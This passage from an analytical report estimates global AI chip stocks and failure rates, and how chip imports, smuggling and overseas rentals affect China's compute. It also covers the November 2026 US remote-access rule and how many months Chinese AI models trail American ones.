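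More chips also mean more interruptions. At 100,000 chips, Meta has a failure every 18 minutes and a full restart takes about 10 minutes, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues propose restarting only the group that contains the fault while the other groups continue. In their tests on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall to three minutes, which would raise the share of time spent training to 80%.

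Replacing 100,000 H100s would take about 317,000 A100s. If A100s failed as often as H100s, the cluster would be interrupted every 5.7 minutes, so a system that needs 10 minutes to restart would make no progress. Even if each interruption stalled training for only three minutes, the cluster would train less than half the time. The A100's lower rate of memory errors would help somewhat, but memory caused only 23% of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-chip job.

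### Used and repaired chips

Used chips are most valuable if they stay in the data center where they were installed. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 included the chips' network, cooling and power supply. Someone who buys loose servers has to provide these separately.

Chinese buyers can import used V100s without a US export licence, but the A100 and newer chips need one, although Washington has since agreed to allow some H200 exports. At the end of 2024, the V100's generation made up only 2% of Nvidia's installed computing power, compared with 21% for the A100's and 77% for Hopper. Combined with IFP's count of Hopper chips, these shares imply that all the world's surviving chips of the V100's generation add up to about 90,000 H100e, a tenth of Huawei's 2026 output. V100 servers also need 2.7 times as much power as H200 servers for the same 16-bit work.

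Chips from the A100's generation would give China far more computing power, roughly 900,000 H100 equivalents, or about as much as Huawei makes in 2026. But many owners still use these chips, and sellers would need licences.

A workshop can replace a failed storage drive, network card or cable, and it can move working AI chips from a broken server into a sound one. It cannot easily replace the HBM inside a chip's package, so a serious memory fault will often make the whole package unusable.

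Large operators can send broken hardware back to the manufacturer, as IBM did. An owner in China whose Nvidia chips arrived illegally cannot count on that and has to rely on independent workshops and parts from broken machines. Good repairs would make such a fleet last much longer. If it lost 9% of its chips a year, half would be gone after about seven years. If workshops repaired half of the chips that would otherwise be lost, it would take 15 years to lose half the fleet.

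Buyers also risk getting chips that run but sometimes calculate wrongly. Numerical errors interrupted Meta's 32,000-chip job 37 times. Engineers traced them to only seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. Meta now runs the same short training job repeatedly on a single server and checks that the results are identical. A buyer of used chips could do the same, but would have to test every server.

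### If leading-edge production stopped

A war or blockade around Taiwan could stop most production of advanced AI chips, and so could an international agreement to halt it. The world would then depend on the chips it already had. A simple calculation shows how quickly that stock would shrink:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − annual loss) + new chips

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The total grew 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and at that rate it would reach 52 million by the end of 2026. Nvidia's expected output supports this figure. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia's share of the computing power shipped in late 2025 at 65.5%. If that share held, Nvidia's expected 23 million H100e in 2026 would mean 35 million from all companies, which would bring the total to 55 million.

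In the Taiwan case, TSMC's Arizona plants, Samsung and Intel could still make some advanced chips. If they could replace one-eleventh of 2026's output, which is the ratio of Samsung's contract chipmaking revenue to TSMC's, they would add about 3 million H100e a year. The calculation assumes they add nothing in the first year, because designers would have to adapt their chips to another process and find packaging elsewhere. Under an agreed halt, these factories would stop too.

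Trailing nodes add 1 million H100e a year in both cases. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 880,000 H100e. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000. Korean HBM would lose its main customers, and output could be higher if that HBM reached factories that still made logic dies.

The loss rates in the table are based on the failure data. The rate is 3% if all of Meta's chip faults were fatal, 9% in the Llama study, and 20% for an operator with IBM's lowest failure rate and no repairs.

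| Annual loss | Case | After 1 year (million H100e) | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Taiwan crisis | 51 | 56 | 61 |
| 3% | Agreed halt | 51 | 50 | 49 |
| 9% | Taiwan crisis | 48 | 48 | 47 |
| 9% | Agreed halt | 48 | 42 | 37 |
| 20% | Taiwan crisis | 43 | 34 | 29 |
| 20% | Agreed halt | 43 | 29 | 20 |

The computing power in use might even rise at first. About a fifth of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. If the same were true when production stopped, around 10 million H100e would still come online over the following months.

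A stop in leading-edge chip production would limit computing power mainly by preventing growth. The amount of new computing power sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. One more year at that rate would bring the stock to about 130 million H100e, nearly three times what would be left after a year-long stop.

The largest training runs could keep growing for a while after chip production stopped. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's running total at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e. If it quadrupled that in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, it could quadruple it again after a stop and still hold less than 60% of the remaining compute. Other users would have to give up their chips, and combining so many scattered chips in one run would be difficult. An agreement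 that only halted chip production would therefore not limit the size of training runs for at least a year or two.

The annual loss is the assumption that matters most in the calculation. Raising it from 3% to 20% cuts the five-year stock by more than half in both cases. By comparison, the output of the other leading-edge factories changes the stock by 9 to 12 million H100e, and trailing nodes contribute only 3 to 5 million. The annual loss also has the least evidence behind it. Nearly 90% of the stock at the end of 2026 would be less than two years old, so almost nobody has seen how large numbers of these chips behave after five years of heavy use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips from its totals, because older chips are such a small part of them. If wear made losses climb with age, the stock would hold up for the first few years and then fall faster than the table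 shows. Owners could delay this by running chips cooler and more slowly, and they would have a strong incentive to repair chips they now throw away.

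## Importing, smuggling and renting leading-edge chips

A country's manufacturing lag limits its AI developers only to the extent that they can't use chips made elsewhere. Most American developers use chips made in TSMC's factories in Taiwan, and a Chinese developer that can get the same chips loses little from SMIC's older process. Chinese developers can buy foreign-made chips legally, buy smuggled ones, rent them in a foreign data centre, or design their own and pay a foreign factory to make them.

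Chinese developers have relied heavily on foreign chips. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to a Hutong Research analyst cited by The Straits Times. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips that they used remotely in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Those developers can get Blackwells only by renting or smuggling them. The best Chinese models of 2026 are therefore weak evidence of what a developer could train on Chinese-made chips alone.

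### Chinese compute by source

No estimate covers every source of chips at the same date. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers chips physically in China at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and puts the total at about an eighth of the world's 20 million H100 equivalents. The Institute for Progress (IFP) published newer totals in October, and the Russian site ServerNews reported them.

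| Source of compute | H100e | Date or period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally imported H20s | about 220,000 | 2024 to April 2025 | Epoch AI |
| All legal imports and domestic chips | about 1.2 million | through 2025 | calculated from Epoch AI |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | through 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's production | 880,000 | 2026 only | Epoch AI |
| Chips rented overseas | about 1 million | end of 2026 | IFP |
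| Rented chips in large clusters | about 1.2 million | November 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| All sources | about 2.5 million | April 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| All sources | 4.6 million | October 2026 | IFP |

The last two rows are compatible. The 20 million H100e are chips sold by the end of 2025, so the lower total mostly leaves out 2026. Huawei's 2026 production, plus 700,000 H100e of new capacity at data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia whose tenants are probably Chinese, would explain about three-quarters of the increase. Chips from other Chinese designers and further smuggling could explain the rest. ChinaTalk's newer model implies a higher total of about 6 million.

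Estimates of the rented share vary more than estimates of the amount. Hutong Research estimates that roughly 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms is rented, ChinaTalk estimates a fifth, and IFP's figures imply 22%. ChinaTalk's estimate rises to a third when it counts only clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, because rented chips are in much bigger clusters than domestic ones. In April, ChinaTalk estimated that more than a third of all compute was rented, but it has since changed its model, so the drop to a fifth doesn't mean that Chinese firms rent less.

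These shares can't be added to the smuggled share because they are based on different totals. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e in smuggled chips is about a third of the compute in China at the end of 2025, excluding rented chips. The same 660,000 would be 14% of IFP's 4.6 million H100e, not counting any chips smuggled in 2026.

Rented capacity was also growing faster than the other sources. Before the United States restricted rentals in November 2026, IFP projected that they would grow from 1 million H100e at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. It expected China's total to reach 8.8 million in 2027. Rentals would have provided 1.8 million of the 4.2 million H100e China added that year, or 43%.

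### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

A smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI estimated each stage separately and combined the estimates.

For the first stage, it collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. They cover about 157,000 chips (282,000 H100e), and two cases make up nearly 90% of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that sent it on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites.

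Epoch AI then adjusted the 282,000 in both directions. Some allegations may be false, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China, so it allowed for the possibility that Megaspeed sent none. It also guessed that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggled chips, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. Its median estimate was 530,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Assuming a higher detection rate would lower the estimate almost in proportion.

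The second estimate starts from the black market in China:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of chips that go through sellers

Journalists had found 70 to 100 sellers, and Epoch AI used a range of 38 to 150 for 2024. It assumed that most sellers handled about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and that sellers accounted for about 82% of all smuggled chips. This gave a median estimate of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

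Epoch AI gave the first estimate more weight, but the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the second. Both distributions have a long tail of high values, and averaging random draws from them pushes the median up.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk used that figure to reach its estimate of 452,000 H100e through 2025, and Epoch AI took its range for chips per seller from the same work.

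Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion difference was spent on the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would equal about 180,000 H100e from one country. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, since customs records can differ for legitimate reasons, such as recording a product's origin differently, but it makes a total far below Epoch AI's range hard to believe.

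### Sales of the H20 and H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the United States banned exports of the H800 to China in 2023. Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on the H20 before April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export it. Nvidia had cut the chip's arithmetic speed to comply with the rules, so buyers paid about $82,000 per H100-equivalent of computing power, more than twice the price of an H100. The H20 is better suited to running finished models than to training them.

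The licence requirement moved some of the demand to the black market. Smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025, according to a *Financial Times* investigation that Epoch AI cites. The most widely available smuggled chip was Nvidia's B200, which is better than the H20. The US lifted its H20 restrictions in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

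Much the same happened with the H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has more memory. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the US government would refuse licences for the H200 and similar or weaker chips, and officials would instead review each application. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the new policy had strict conditions, and the United States also raised tariffs at that time on chips of the same performance.

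Nvidia received some licences, but Beijing urged companies to use domestic chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong, Reuters reported in early November. Later that month, Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already resigned during a scandal over chip diversion and alleged espionage. The board reinstated him on 23 November but set up a committee to oversee compliance with export controls.

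The shortage of Nvidia chips in China is partly Beijing's choice. A developer there may be unable to use an H200 even when Nvidia has a US licence to sell it.

### Renting chips overseas

For years, US export rules controlled where a chip went but not who used it over the internet. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology. The government could have attached conditions to the licences of foreign data centres, but the Carnegie Endowment suggests that officials did not see remote access as an urgent enough threat.

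About 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, in southern Malaysia, close to Singapore. Chinese companies can also rent chips inside the United States, but probably prefer other countries because US agencies have more power to collect intelligence at home.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. According to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, BIS restated this on 31 May 2026 because its decision a year earlier not to enforce another set of rules had caused confusion. One industry source cited in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* said that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in the meantime. The guidance let existing data centres keep using these chips.

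ByteDance and Alibaba also applied for permission to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without a decision. Approval would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies use abroad.

### The November 2026 rule

The US Bureau of Industry and Security released a rule on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the site will provide a significant volume of computing power to Chinese companies, companies with a Chinese parent, or companies from Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo. Officials decide on licence applications case by case.

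The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A 100-day training run on that many chips at 40% utilisation would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of what Huawei used to train its Pangu Ultra model in 2025.

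Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid:

- Data centres that pool their computing power count as one site, so a provider can't stay below the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between buildings.
- If a data centre can't or won't give enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use.
- The rule also applies to chips already abroad. A data centre that starts to serve Chinese customers above the threshold needs a licence, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.
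- Exporters need a licence for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States.

Data centres that already served Chinese customers must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that BIS has since confirmed the deadline as 17 February 2027. So most of the rented compute could still be running in early December.

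The rule also affects Chinese companies that design chips for foreign factories to make. Some had used a procedure that let a factory clear an advanced chip without an individual licence, but BIS closed it to them. TSMC then suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers and steered them towards its 28 nm and 40 nm processes, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Designers that want a more advanced process will need SMIC's limited capacity.

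Enforcement could still leave large gaps. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks products, posts or videos for each user. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. ByteDance could say it uses those chips to recommend videos, and according to ChinaTalk, BIS alone will decide how to interpret and check such claims. The rule also does not yet cover data centres inside the United States.

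The rule's legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the bureau thought existing law was not enough. Political support is uncertain. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, but the Commerce Department has to enforce it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) considers a middle path more likely than either strict enforcement or a deal with China.

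### What Chinese companies expect

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably slow the training of the company's next model. But Tencent expected little harm to its cloud revenue, because its cloud customers mainly run finished models. Its strategy chief said in The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* that the company can now run finished models on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. On 19 November, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 GW of data-centre capacity.

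By early December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were shifting parts of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips and was considering shifting as much as half of its budget for buying and renting them to domestic chips. At autumn prices, a dollar spent on Huawei's Ascend 950DT bought about a sixth as much 4-bit arithmetic as a dollar spent on Nvidia's B300. If the same ratio held for Tencent's whole budget, shifting half of it would give the company about 58% of the compute it had planned.

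Even that depends on whether Tencent can find the domestic chips. DeepSeek and other buyers already wait more than a year for the newest ones. AsiaOne reports that total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies will probably slow as well. The companies have few other ways to use the money they cannot spend on Nvidia chips.

Start-ups are more exposed because they own fewer chips and may have to rent from their larger rivals. The gap between Moonshot AI's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company loses all overseas compute, according to a person familiar with it. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but was behind schedule by the 26th. One source said the rule could push the release into 2027. The rule had been in force for only a week by then, so it probably does not explain the whole delay. US companies had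 also begun to stop Chinese developers from training models on the outputs of American ones.

### Should the United States sell older chips to China?

Before Washington changed its policy in January 2026, IFP estimated how selling Hopper chips such as the H200 to China would affect the US advantage in compute. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much compute as China from chips made in 2026. Unrestricted Hopper sales would reduce the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The result depends on how many chips Chinese companies buy and on whether developers use 4-bit numbers, which Hopper chips can't process directly.

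The lowest figure assumes enormous sales, and the 600,000 H200s that Beijing held back would have had a smaller effect. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is about 26 times Huawei's. Moving 600,000 H100e from Nvidia's total to Huawei's lowers the ratio to about 15. The gap would still be wide, but China would have received 68% more new compute than Huawei alone could provide.

Supporters of Chinese access to foreign chips argue that it draws customers away from China's domestic chipmakers. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column in Hindustan Times, makes this argument about offshore data centres and adds that the United States may be able to observe the data going in and out of them. Beijing seems concerned that domestic chipmakers will lose customers, since it has limited imports of both the H20 and the H200.

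This argument is weak while domestic chips are scarce. An imported H200 replaces an Ascend only if Huawei would otherwise have sold that Ascend, and in 2026 Huawei could not make enough chips for its customers. Nearly all of the imported compute would therefore have added to the domestic supply. Over several years, imports could still hurt Huawei by giving developers less reason to help improve its software.

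Selling H200s to Chinese customers can also leave fewer chips for buyers elsewhere, because Nvidia makes the H200 and Blackwell on related TSMC processes and both need HBM. This matters most when factories and memory makers are already short of capacity, as they were in 2026.

Renting gives the United States more control than selling. It can pressure a data centre in Malaysia to drop a customer, as the November rule does, but it can't recover an H200 from Shenzhen. This advantage depends on enforcement, because a data centre that hides its customers or passes chips to smugglers gives China the same compute without US control.

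## From less compute to later AI models

A developer with less training compute than its rival can still match what the rival used some time ago. If training compute grows at a steady rate, the length of the delay follows from the size of the gap:

lag in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

The compute gap, R, is the leader's training compute divided by the follower's, and g is the factor by which both grow each year. If R is 25 and g is 5, the follower is two years behind, because 5 × 5 = 25.

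### The compute gap in months

Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of four to six), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, dates from July 2025, so the growth rate since then is less certain. The table shows the lag in months.

| Compute gap (R) | g = 4 | g = 5 | g = 6 | g = 2.5 |
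|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10 | 8 | 7 | 14 |
| 10-fold | 20 | 17 | 15 | 30 |
| 25-fold | 28 | 24 | 22 | 42 |

The last column assumes that training compute grows only as fast as the computing power of newly sold AI chips. Training compute has grown faster than that, partly because the leading developers took a rising share of the world's chips and trained their models for longer. Epoch AI expects that raising this share will become harder within a few years. It also estimates that training runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and that frontier developers will reach this limit around 2027. If growth in training compute slows, the same compute gap will mean a longer lag.

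### Why Chinese developers are not 25 times behind

The 25-fold gap between Nvidia and Huawei is in one year's output. Chinese developers also use chips from earlier years and foreign chips that they import, smuggle or rent, which narrows the gap in compute available to developers. American developers also have suppliers other than Nvidia, which widens it.

National shares are a better guide. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. That is a sevenfold gap, or about 15 months by the formula. The gap would be smaller if it counted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

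The gap between individual developers can be wider than the gap between their countries. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, note that dozens of Chinese developers share the country's chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. A developer limited to Horinger would have 14 times less capacity than one with all of Colossus 2, which is a lag of about 20 months. But Chinese developers that rent large clusters abroad are not limited to sites like Horinger.

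### How far Chinese models trail

Most measured lags are much shorter than 15 months. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025. If compute grows fivefold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to only a 2.6-fold gap in compute.

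Government testers get similar results. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks up when American models reached the same ability. By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind them in spring 2026. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

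In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 just after its July release. The model's preliminary ECI score fell between those of two OpenAI models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives more weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, the lag was under two months.

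Other estimates cover only cyber skills, or cover all open-weight models, which anyone can download. The leading open-weight models of 2026 are Chinese. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* examined its successor.

| Model | What the tests cover | Lag (months) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | General ability (ECI) | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
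| Best open-weight models since January 2026 | General ability (ECI) | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | about 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | about 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 | Barry |
| Kimi K3 | General ability (preliminary ECI) | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 | scaling01 |

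A model's lag on its release day grows until the next release. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and that the lag may be up to nine months.

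All these figures measure how long ago American models had the ability that Chinese ones have now. Estimates of how long China will need to match today's best American model are usually longer. In July, scaling01 projected that Moonshot or Z.AI would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview nearly nine months after its April launch if they kept up their pace. The projection was 11 months using the slower trend for Chinese models as a whole.

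### Newer algorithms

The formula overstates the lag because it ignores improvements in algorithms. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute can train with today's methods, which the leader didn't have 17 months ago. If better methods multiply what each unit of compute achieves by a factor of a every year, and both sides have them, the formula becomes:

lag in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(g × a)

Epoch AI's data give a rough lower limit for a. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took an estimated 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, which came out 32 months earlier. Yet Kimi scored 19 points higher on the ECI. Methods would have to improve 1.8-fold a year just to match GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute, so the true rate must be higher unless Moonshot got much of its improvement from other companies' models.

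If *a* is 1.8, the sevenfold national gap becomes a lag of 11 months instead of 15. If *a* is 3, the lag is nine months. Better algorithms alone could therefore explain much of the difference between the lag the simple formula gives and the measured lag.

In this calculation, the lag is shorter only because the leader makes more progress each month. The gap in ability between the two sides stays the same, and to close it, Chinese developers would need better algorithms than their American rivals. Z.AI says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three to four times as large, but American developers could adopt a similar one.

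### Concentrating chips on one run

A developer can also make up for having less compute by using a larger share of it for one training run. The leading American developers now use little of their compute for pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will fall from 67% in early 2024 to 7% by late 2026. A developer with a seventh of that combined compute could match the amount they use for pretraining by devoting half of its chips to it.

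Chinese developers could have concentrated far more of their chips on a single training run in 2025. About 1,200 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation could have performed all of Kimi K2 Thinking's training. That many H100s would provide less than a thousandth of the AI computing power in China at the end of that year. The national chip shortage therefore did not directly limit the size of such a run, although one company's share of the chips might have.

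Moonshot has since trained a much larger model, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, about as many as outside estimates give for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Parameter count doesn't measure training compute, so this doesn't prove that Moonshot used as much compute as OpenAI. But it suggests that a company with far fewer chips can still devote enough of them to one flagship model to reach about that size.

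### Copying methods and distilling models

A follower can skip many failed experiments because the leader has already shown what works. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. R1 scored 139 on the ECI, above OpenAI's o1-mini (137) from September and below the full o1 (143) from December.

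Chinese developers can also learn directly from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The developer then benefits from the compute the stronger model's owner has already used. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same month, three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models.

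It is hard to measure how much distillation helps. Chinese developers' scores on Artificial Analysis's index began rising faster than American developers' scores between about August and October 2025. Distillation is one possible cause suggested by scaling01, who also lists others, including luck and the choice of China's two fastest-improving developers for the comparison.

Reports on the effects of blocking distillation are better evidence, though their sources are anonymous. One person told Reuters that American safeguards had helped to delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters. Another said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

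Distillation can probably replace compute better in post-training, the later stage that refines a model for particular tasks, than in pretraining. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training and so delays intermediate releases. Losing overseas chips would do more damage to the large pretraining runs behind flagship models.

### What the benchmarks miss

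The lag looks short partly because of the choice of tests. V4 Pro was two months behind American models in DeepSeek's own results and eight months behind in CAISI's tests. On three public mathematics tests, it came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which has models rewrite programs in another programming language, it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%. PortBench is unpublished, so developers can't train for it.

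Kimi K3's results were just as uneven. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, but those included no cyber tests and little mathematics. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in 41 tasks based on real flaws in browser software, Kimi never achieved the most serious result, which was running any code it chose. The best American models did so in 20 of the tasks on average. In a simulated company network, Kimi completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, while the best American models completed 28.5.

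The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this weakness. That is plausible because American models often refuse requests for attack code, so their answers would contain little of it for a distilled model to learn from.

Scores near the top of a test can also make a gap look small. In a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis reported in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, a public set of tests, and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. DeepSeek's model therefore missed 14% more points than Anthropic's. Using one set of tests for every year also causes problems because, as Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, each benchmark is a product of its era.

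Comparisons of released models leave out the models companies use only internally. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026. Claude Fable 5, which scores about the same on the ECI, became public in June, three and a half months later. Chinese developers may also hold models back, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing. The gap between the best internal American and Chinese models is therefore probably wider than the gap between released ones.

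### Research, users and AI researchers compete for chips

Concentrating chips on one training run leaves fewer for everything else. If a leader has 100 units of compute, a follower has 14, and each spends 7 on pretraining, the leader has 93 units left and the follower has 7. The leader then has about 13 times as much compute for all other work, though its total compute is only about seven times the follower's.

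Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute rises from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the attempts that score well. Every attempt takes compute, and so does every experiment with a new method. Qian writes that a shortage of compute leaves Chinese researchers less free to test ideas, which also makes it harder for their companies to recruit from the United States.

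Serving users also takes chips, and a developer with fewer chips doesn't necessarily have fewer users. If the leader uses 40 of its 100 units of compute to serve users and a follower uses 6 of its 10, the leader has 60 left and the follower has 4, so the gap grows from tenfold to 15-fold. Chinese developers also earn little from their users to spend on new chips. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and DeepSeek's and Tencent's chatbots are free.

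AI systems that help with research add a newer demand for compute. According to Globaia's summary of an October 2026 estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mainly because AI helps human researchers, and rules out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

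If the leader moved twice as fast while a follower kept to the old pace, the follower's lag would grow by six months every year. The follower can use AI assistants too, but it needs chips to run them, and its models are weaker. The difference may be small for some work. In July, for example, Kimi K3 was among the best models at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, so the speed-up may be partly specific to Anthropic.

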